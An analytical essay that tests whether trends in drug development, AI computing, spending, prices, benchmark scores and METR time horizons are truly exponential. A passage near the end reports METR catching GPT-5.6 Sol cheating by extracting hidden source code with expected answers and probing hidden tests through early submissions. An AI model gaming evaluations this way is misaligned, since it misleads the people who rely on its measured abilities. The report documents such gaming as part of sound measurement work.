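| New US drugs approved per year | 2000–2024 | 1 | Flat for decades, then a rise | 4.4% | *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* |
| Drugs in development | 2001–2025 | 2 | Steady rise, then roughly flat | 5.9% | Fierce Biotech |
| Large companies' cost per new drug | 2010–2025 | 1.2 | Too few doublings to tell | 5.5% | Deloitte |
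| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 1950s–2011 | About 7 | Exponential, perhaps speeding up | 9.8% | Stevenson and Kording |
| Neurons recorded optically | Up to 2021 | Not stated | Uncertain | Over 41% | xcorr |
| Structures in the Protein Data Bank | 1971–2025 | 15 | Probably slowing | 21% | *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search of geometrical attributes* |
| Biotechnology's economic impact | Not stated | Not stated | Uncertain | About 10% | Stanford Emerging Technology Review |

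Only two of the eight trends, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes and (until 2010) the number of drugs per research dollar, have changed at a roughly constant percentage rate over more than three doublings. Yearly approvals clearly have not, since they stayed within the same range for decades before they rose. The evidence on the other five is too thin to decide. The sample mostly shows that few biotechnology trends have been measured well enough to tell whether they are strictly exponential, so it doesn't establish that few of them are.

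The thesis is much better supported if "exponential" means "as fast as computer chips". A doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, and only optical recording grew that fast. Five of the other seven trends changed by less than 10% a year, and two of those five were getting worse, as drugs per research dollar fell and large companies' cost per new drug rose.

A trend can pass either test and fail the other. The cost of sequencing DNA fell very fast but unevenly, while the price of short DNA strands fell slowly, and fairly steadily until 2006.

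Slow exponential trends still deserve attention. A quantity that grows 9.8% a year increases almost 17-fold in 30 years. If such a trend lasts, someone who dismisses it because it is slower than Moore's law will be badly wrong about the 2050s.

### Why cheaper tools have not brought more medicines

Between 1950 and 2010, many of the tools of drug research became orders of magnitude cheaper or faster, yet the number of new drugs per research dollar fell to a hundredth of what it had been. Part of the explanation is that those tools account for a small share of spending. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which estimated that work before human trials makes up only 7% of direct spending on a new drug, while the three phases of trials before approval make up about 68%.

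Clinical trials have meanwhile become more expensive. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, recalls that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988, and says that it can now cost as much as $500,000. The first figure is an ordinary cost and the second an extreme one, so the typical increase is less than fiftyfold. Trials are also slow because doctors have to recruit patients and then wait to see what happens to them, which no laboratory tool can change.

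The 7% figure nevertheless understates what better early research could do. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies pay for trials of roughly ten candidates to get one approval. If early research doubled the success rate to 20%, they would need only five, and spending on trials per approved drug would fall by about half. But according to Lubroth, clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years because companies used cheap tools to test more candidates without getting better at picking the right ones.

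Scannell calls the missing quality predictive validity. A laboratory model, such as a mouse with a version of the disease, has high predictive validity if it ranks candidate drugs in the same order as a test in patients would. He calculates that raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that candidates' true merit and their laboratory scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. A company screens N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The expected merit of its choice is

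expected merit = ρ × M(N)

where M(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. M rises very slowly, from 3.85 for ten thousand draws to 4.86 for a million. The table gives the expected merit in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates screened | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 2.43 |

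Screening a million candidates with the worse model gives almost exactly the same result as screening ten thousand with the better one. The same hundredfold increase in candidates helps more in small screens. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the expected merit, and the correlation would have to double to match that. More screening helps least for drug companies that already screen enormous collections.

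Some of the most successful early drug research used slow tests that closely resembled the real disease. In the 1960s James Black's team developed beta blockers, a class of heart drug, using what Scannell recalls as pieces of beating guinea pig heart. In the early 1970s Black's colleagues tested drugs against stomach acid in live animals, which let them measure potency, side effects and the drug's behaviour in the body together. Each round of tests was expensive and covered very few compounds. From the 1980s, companies increasingly picked a single protein and searched for the compounds that bound to it most tightly. This was much quicker, but often produced compounds that were potent but bad in every other respect.

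Good disease models also tend to become obsolete because they work. A model that predicts well leads to effective drugs, and when their patents expire, cheap generics remove the incentive to keep working on that disease. This happened with animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure. Most of the remaining diseases, such as advanced Alzheimer's, have poor models. The average quality of models across the industry can therefore fall even while researchers improve individual ones.

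Patents reward companies much more for new compounds than for better models. Scannell explains that once early trials show that a mechanism works, competitors can make their own drugs that target it without paying for the model used to find it. In 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials, chosen using models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

Price competition doesn't correct this. While a patent lasts, no rival can sell the same drug, so a company that saves money on research has little reason to charge less. Once the patent expires, competition is so fierce that a new drug for the same disease struggles to earn anything. Scannell's work with game theorists suggests that when a better tool creates value, large companies at the end of the chain may capture most of it, leaving less for the people who build tools. In DNA sequencing, by contrast, a laboratory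 that bought a better machine got cheaper data straight away.

### The case that biotechnology is accelerating

Some people who say biotechnology is advancing quickly are measuring how widely it has spread rather than how many medicines it produces. Rob Carlson's curves, for example, track how much DNA one person can read or write in a day. As machines take over more of the work, people with less training can do what once needed a specialist. Eroom's law does not measure this progress.

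But output per person doesn't show how many people can do the work or how much skill they still need. According to The Century of Biology, about two-thirds of applications for first human trials now come from businesses with annual sales below $500 million and research budgets below $200 million. This shows that drug research has moved out of large organisations, but not that it has become easier, because small companies can employ very experienced scientists. Researchers could measure directly whether it has become easier by giving untrained people the same laboratory task every few years, with the tools then available, and recording how many succeed.

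The other argument for acceleration is based on AI. The Century of Biology accepts that trials are the main cause of Eroom's law, but argues that they matter less to small companies, which often sell a drug before the most expensive trials begin. Early research makes up about 30% of spending up to the end of Phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, compared with 7% of total spending. Faster discovery could therefore raise investors' returns and bring more money into the field well before it affects approvals.

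The newsletter's strongest evidence comes from older technologies. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, and biological drugs such as antibodies succeed about twice as often as small molecules. The newsletter overstates the second gain when it says the failure rate halves. If success rises from 10% to 20%, failure only falls from 90% to 80%. But the number of candidates needed per approval does halve, which reduces costs.

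These are one-time gains. Doubling or tripling the success rate would offset 9 to 14 years of Eroom's law at its old pace, and then the decline could resume. A single improvement of the same size from AI would benefit patients greatly, but it would shift the trend upwards without making it exponential. Exponential growth would require a series of such improvements, each about as large in percentage terms as the last. The newsletter also describes a thought experiment in which approvals rise from about 50 a year to 500 as trials become ten times cheaper and many become five times faster, partly through changes in regulation.

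Scannell asks optimists why AI should raise overall productivity when DNA sequencing, protein crystallography and genetically modified mice did not. Drug researchers have used earlier versions of many of these computer methods for decades. He thinks biology is often short of good data rather than good algorithms, and he told Lubroth that training AI on poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He also thinks new data are slow to produce.

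He is more hopeful about companies that collect realistic human data first and then use AI to learn more from them. One of his examples is Noetik, which The Century of Biology also singles out for its work with human tissue samples. The sceptic and the investor largely agree on what good AI research would look like, but they differ over how much of it there will be and how soon it will matter.

Scannell calls the wildest forecasts "preposterous", but he doesn't claim that the effect will stay small. He borrows an analogy from David Shaywitz about American factories, which adopted electricity quickly but gained little at first. Owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The large gains came over the next 20 to 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around power delivered to each workstation. If drug research follows the same path, a disappointing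 first decade would be poor evidence about the second. But the analogy can't show that the gains will come, and people could use it to excuse almost any delay.

The latest figures don't show drug development accelerating. Approvals fell from 50 in 2024 to 46 in 2025, the number of drugs in development stopped growing, and the largest companies' costs per drug reached a new high. These figures are weak evidence against AI speeding up drug development, because drugs approved in 2025 began development years earlier, with older tools. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* attributes the dip in approvals to the new US administration rather than to the industry's performance.

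The evidence in AI's favour is also thin. The Century of Biology reports that AI-based companies are already making drugs faster and with more success in trials, but these companies describe themselves as AI-based and have an interest in the result. Deloitte notes that every edition of its annual study named a technology as the likely solution, and that each technology took longer to produce results than optimists expected. It still considers today's AI more powerful than those technologies, and argues for judging AI's effect on research by time and cost, especially by whether fewer drugs fail in late trials.

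Phase 2 trials would give an answer years before a difference appeared in approvals. Researchers could compare success rates for drugs that companies chose with and without AI, matched by disease and type of drug. They would need to list the AI-chosen drugs before the results came in, because companies will be quicker to mention AI's role in a success than in a failure.

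## AI computing power, spending and prices

AI's inputs, which analysts measure in operations, watts and dollars, are easier to test for exponential growth than most of biotechnology. Much of the data below comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. For the largest computing clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) contains records of about 500 systems.

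| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of the largest language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 13 |
| Performance of the leading clusters | 2019 – March 2025 | 2.5-fold | 8 |
| Power needs of the leading clusters | 2019 – March 2025 | 2.0-fold | 6 |
| Hardware cost of the leading clusters | 2019 – March 2025 | 1.9-fold | 6 |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | August 2024 – May 2026 | 3.3-fold | 3.2 |
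| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | About 3 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 1.3 |
| Capital spending of four large companies | 2025–2026 (planned) | 1.77-fold | 0.8 |

### Training compute

Training compute has by far the longest record of the eight. The Protein Data Bank took 54 years to double 15 times, whereas training compute doubled 13 times in about six years.

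In 2024 Epoch AI tested whether the growth was exponential. For notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and no other curve fitted reliably better than a simple exponential. For the ten largest models at each date, however, a curve with a change of rate fitted better every time the analysts resampled the data. Their growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. A possible reason is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could grow quickly until they needed clusters of their own, but the analysts weren't confident of this. The 4.2-fold figure excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

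They also checked the trend by extending it from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Growth of 4-fold or 5-fold a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁵ operations by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and their estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. But the 4-fold and 5-fold rates came from data that included GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 gave growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extended to March 2023, these earlier rates give 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That range includes the estimate for GPT-4, but its upper end is nearly nine times its lower end.

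xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, provides a fairer test. It used about ten times as many operations as Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, which used about 5 × 10²⁵. That is growth of 4.3-fold a year, within the range of 4 to 5 that the analysts had recommended in 2024.

The record stops at Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run, because companies rarely publish the training compute of closed models. If growth continued at 5-fold a year, the largest run in autumn 2026 would be about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, but no published estimate exists for comparison. About three doubling times have passed since Grok 4, and a logistic curve can go from 10% of its ceiling to its inflection point in that time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use. These estimates may fill part of this gap in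 the record, although a company's total doesn't show the size of its largest training run.

### More money, better chips and longer runs

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that from 2018 onwards, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold annual growth, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth in the same models' compute, because many models lack data on at least one factor. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for the rest.

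The growth in training time has an economic limit. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a very long run may finish behind a shorter one that began later. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and each run keeps whatever was available at its start. For a run of L years that must finish by a fixed date,

result ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold a year. Then g is 1.40 and the best L is 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's published estimate of 8.6 months.

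Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, doubling every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. Developers could compensate by buying chips faster, but that would cost more.

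Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in the computing power used to train AI models. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth in computing power, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

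Chips have improved unevenly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is a single step covering 1.3 doublings, so the average of 49% a year is weak evidence about the shape of the growth curve. The average is the same over a longer period, though, since Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did nine years earlier, in 2016.

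Part of any future gain in performance per dollar could come from lower profit margins. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 when the TPU is priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia. If buyers switched to chips sold at lower margins, performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress.

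### Clusters and data centres

Pilz and colleagues fitted their trend to clusters that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. The performance of company-owned clusters grew 2.7-fold a year. Training compute could grow much faster than cluster performance because training time also grew, by 1.53-fold a year, and 2.7 times 1.53 is about 4.1.

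The computing power of the record holders grew more slowly than the fitted trend. Colossus, the xAI cluster that led in March 2025, was just over 50 times as powerful as Summit, the leader in January 2019. That is growth of about 1.9-fold a year. At the fitted rate of 2.5-fold a year, Colossus would have been nearly 300 times as powerful. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 far above their later trend. They couldn't tell whether those systems remained the largest until 2021 or whether the data miss some systems in between. The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting point, even for a series with eight doublings.

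A newer series measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months. It estimated this growth rate from only ten data points, and when it varied the data within their likely errors, most estimates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

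The same analysis predicts a pause in growth, with no site much larger than the current leader, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If it does, the largest site's capacity will have grown an average of 3.1-fold a year since August 2024, despite more than a year of almost no growth. Someone who fitted a logistic curve in mid-2027 might well conclude that the trend had ended.

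Such forecasts are possible because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and permits and satellite images show which sites are under construction. Delays are still likely, but for this quantity a list of those sites is a much better guide to the next two years than any curve fitted to past data.

### Spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. That would be a 1.77-fold increase, but two yearly totals less than one doubling apart can't show whether growth is exponential. The totals also include projects unrelated to AI and leave out other companies' AI spending. Epoch AI says worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

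If the four companies' investment kept growing 1.77-fold a year, it would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to about $7.1 trillion in 2030. If world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the investment would go from 0.6% of world output to about 5% by 2030. It would exceed world output in 2036, so its growth rate must fall before then.

A more realistic ceiling narrows the range of possible end dates for the trend. On the same assumptions, the companies' investment would pass 2% of world output in 2029 and 10% in 2032. Even if investors were willing to commit five times as much, the trend would therefore last only three years longer. Long before that, the companies may be limited by the cash their own businesses bring in.

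Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of those four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can keep investing after that by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. But lenders and shareholders would then have to believe that AI will earn enough to repay them, and growth could slow simply because they changed their minds.

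### Power and chips

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if their trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost about $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They considered the chips and money achievable, since investors had already announced $500 billion for a single project, Stargate. They expected power to be the main constraint because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses.

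So far, power needs have stayed close to their trend. Colossus used about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and doubling every year would bring that to about 950 by November 2026. Epoch AI describes today's largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. Going from one gigawatt to nine would take about 3.2 more doublings. Developers could ease the power constraint by spreading a training run over several sites, so a limit on one site's power would not necessarily limit training compute.

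The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with every nine months for new sales.

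The training compute of the largest models has grown about twice as fast as chip sales, which can't continue indefinitely. If a developer uses 10% of all new chips, and its needs grow fivefold a year while production grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year and reaches 80% after three years. Longer training runs can reduce the need for new chips a little. Epoch AI makes a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose compute has grown faster than the world's total. Once they use a large share of that total, their growth will depend on chip production, and Epoch AI says speeding that up would take "dramatic economic changes".

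Chips can also do more useful work without a matching increase in peak speed. In a November entry, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit on how much arithmetic chips can do therefore doesn't set an equally strict limit on what people can do with AI.

### Falling prices and rising costs

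Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. According to Epoch AI, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied by task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates of price declines from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest rate can't last long, because at 900-fold a year a $100 job would cost about a hundredth of a cent after two years.

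The price of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled the prices of running benchmarks and found that, for the best models, the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They also note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

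The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of the best available score rises. In an invented example, this year's best model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 10 cents. Next year, a small model gets the same score with as many tokens at $1 per million, so the task costs 1 cent, a tenfold fall. The new best model still costs $10 per million tokens but uses 200,000 tokens to reason through the task, which brings the cost to $2, 20 times what the best model cost a year earlier.

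Whether costs appear to rise or fall can also depend on the dates chosen. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, one of Mollick's benchmarks, the cost per attempt fell by two-thirds from o1 to GPT-5.1, then rose 29-fold with GPT-5.4, partly because GPT-5.4 ran at a higher setting. A chart starting with o1 would show AI getting cheaper if it ended with GPT-5.1 and more expensive if it ended with GPT-5.4.

Total spending can rise even as prices fall if usage grows enough. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, recently doubled about every month. At that pace, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimated the start of the latest growth phase from the data itself. This method is suited to finding a recent burst of growth, but it provides only weak evidence about how long the burst will last.

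### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. How fast this happens is probably the least certain of all the rates behind AI progress. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their scale, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their central values of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, that is about 6-fold a year. Their full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no improvement, to 50-fold.

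The range is so wide mainly because k is hard to measure. Measuring it requires models of different sizes trained in the same way, and Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. A small error in k has a large effect on the estimate. Capability at the frontier rose 0.55 units a year. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, and ln 4.5 is 1.5, so compute explains 1.5k of the yearly rise and algorithms explain the remaining 0.55 − 1.5k. Efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20, and about 22-fold with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. If models gain less from extra compute, better algorithms must explain more of their progress, and each unit of progress also counts as a larger saving in compute.

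Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The table compares their central estimate with four others that Tadepalli collected, converted to yearly factors.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute for a fixed capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
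| Training compute for fixed language performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training compute for fixed accuracy at classifying images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | Not given |

These estimates differ partly because the second covers running a finished model, while the others cover training one. Raw prices for running models fell much faster than 3.2-fold, partly because developers can make a small model cheaper to run by using extra compute to train it or a large model to teach it.

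The lowest figure comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training compute increases, and a factor of only about 2.6 came from changes that don't depend on scale. If the researchers are right, much of the progress in algorithms depended on larger training runs, so slower growth in compute would also slow the gains in efficiency.

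Tadepalli uses these estimates to ask whether AI research could accelerate itself without any more computing power or human researchers. In his model, this requires AI to gain the ability to do new kinds of research tasks fast enough, and to become efficient enough to supply more automated research from the same chips. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He doesn't treat that figure as a probability, because it depends on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The acceleration occurs in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest. He calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

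## AI benchmark scores and task lengths

Fast growth in money and computing power doesn't show how fast AI models are improving. People who call that improvement exponential usually point to a benchmark score that rose sharply within months, or to METR's time horizon, which has grown for years.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

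The score doubled 4.3 times in 14 months, or once every 3.3 months, but it cannot double again. Two scores are also not enough to determine the shape of the rise between them. Halfway through, in February 2026, the score would be 22% on an exponential curve through both scores, 51% on a straight line, and 59% if the log-odds rose steadily. The doubling time also depends on the unit. Measured in odds, the same rise is 9.6 doublings, or one every month and a half.

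ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The score doubled about every three weeks up to July but only once in the next six weeks, which looks like a sharp slowdown. In log-odds, it rose almost steadily, by 1.1 a month up to July and 1.0 a month afterwards. Three scores are too few to show whether doubling time or log-odds describes the trend better, especially as log-odds are unreliable at scores as low as 0.5%.

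In both runs, models went from almost complete failure to success on difficult tasks in a very short time. The time needed depends partly on the test. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D), so the same gain in capability raises the score more on a benchmark with a steeper slope α. Going from 5% to 97.6% adds about 6.6 to the log-odds. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, this takes just over 14 months on a benchmark with a slope of 10 and 29 months on one with a slope of 5.

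Benchmark developers also more or less aim for scores to rise quickly. In a January note on the limits of its own work, METR (2026) says that it, like most developers, mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If developers guess well, scores will rise from near zero to near 100% in about that time, even if progress is steady.

A benchmark can also change between measurements. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems of Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different sets. This can explain only a little of the rise. Even if every correct solution to 42% of the original problems had been marked wrong, the 2025 score would have been about 9% without those problems. The correction matters more for scores near the top, because faulty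 problems lower the highest score that correct answers can earn.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and the model's actions back to the task. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. In log-odds, changing the harness added 6.4, while all the new models since March had added 5.8, raising the score from 0.5% to 62.7%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would mix progress in models with the effect of changing the harness.

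Training aimed at a test is harder to detect. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. METR points out that any task a program can mark could be used for this training. Even without cheating, a developer who trains a model on thousands of similar puzzles may raise its benchmark score much faster than its ability at work that looks different.

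### How METR estimates a time horizon

Each AI model attempts each of METR's 228 tasks about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure. METR then fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes people, and σ is the logistic function. The two unknowns for each AI model are its 50% horizon, h, and the slope β, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon at any other success rate:

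horizon at probability p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model's 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that value, doubling a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

To calculate the margin of error, METR repeatedly draws a new sample of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family, so twenty similar tasks don't count as much as twenty different ones.

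The curve fitted to a model's results has only two parameters, so results on very easy tasks can change the model's estimated horizon on long ones. METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

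The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The old procedure penalised steep slopes, so its curves were slightly too shallow and overestimated the time horizons of the strongest models.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 in this table come from METR's January release, before the correction. The last two are later values.

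| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 0.4 |

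The horizon doubled at least eight times in just over three years, which is a good record compared with most trends in biotechnology. Comparisons between neighbouring rows are much less informative. Growth from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a doubling time of six months, and from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 to two months. Each horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so this difference is not good evidence that progress became three times as fast.

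The jump in task length with Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot to create the impression that AI was speeding up in early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found the model slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%.

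A few tasks can also have a large effect on the overall result. Much of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 came from research tasks in which the model has to make a program run better. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and the newer model is unusually good at this type of work in general.

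METR could give only a lower limit for the length of tasks Claude Mythos Preview can complete. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder). If a model succeeds at most of those five, METR has almost no data for estimating the task length at which it would usually fail.

In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its early submissions to uncover hidden tests. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

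| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at METR's fastest estimated rate. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three values robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a horizon estimated partly from the trend can't also be evidence for the trend.

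*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest measurements. The updated test adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon (the length of tasks AI can finish) is doubling every 3.6 months.

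### How the choice of window changes the forecast

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes. The horizon would have to double almost exactly five times to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. The last column shows when it would reach a working month, counting from November 2025 and using the doubling times from the new tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | 167-hour horizon reached |
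| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The fastest and slowest forecasts are 17 months apart, although both come from the same measurements. The starting value matters much less. The March correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 293 minutes, which delays the three dates by between 11 and 25 days. (The doubling time since 2019 combines both task sets, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023.)

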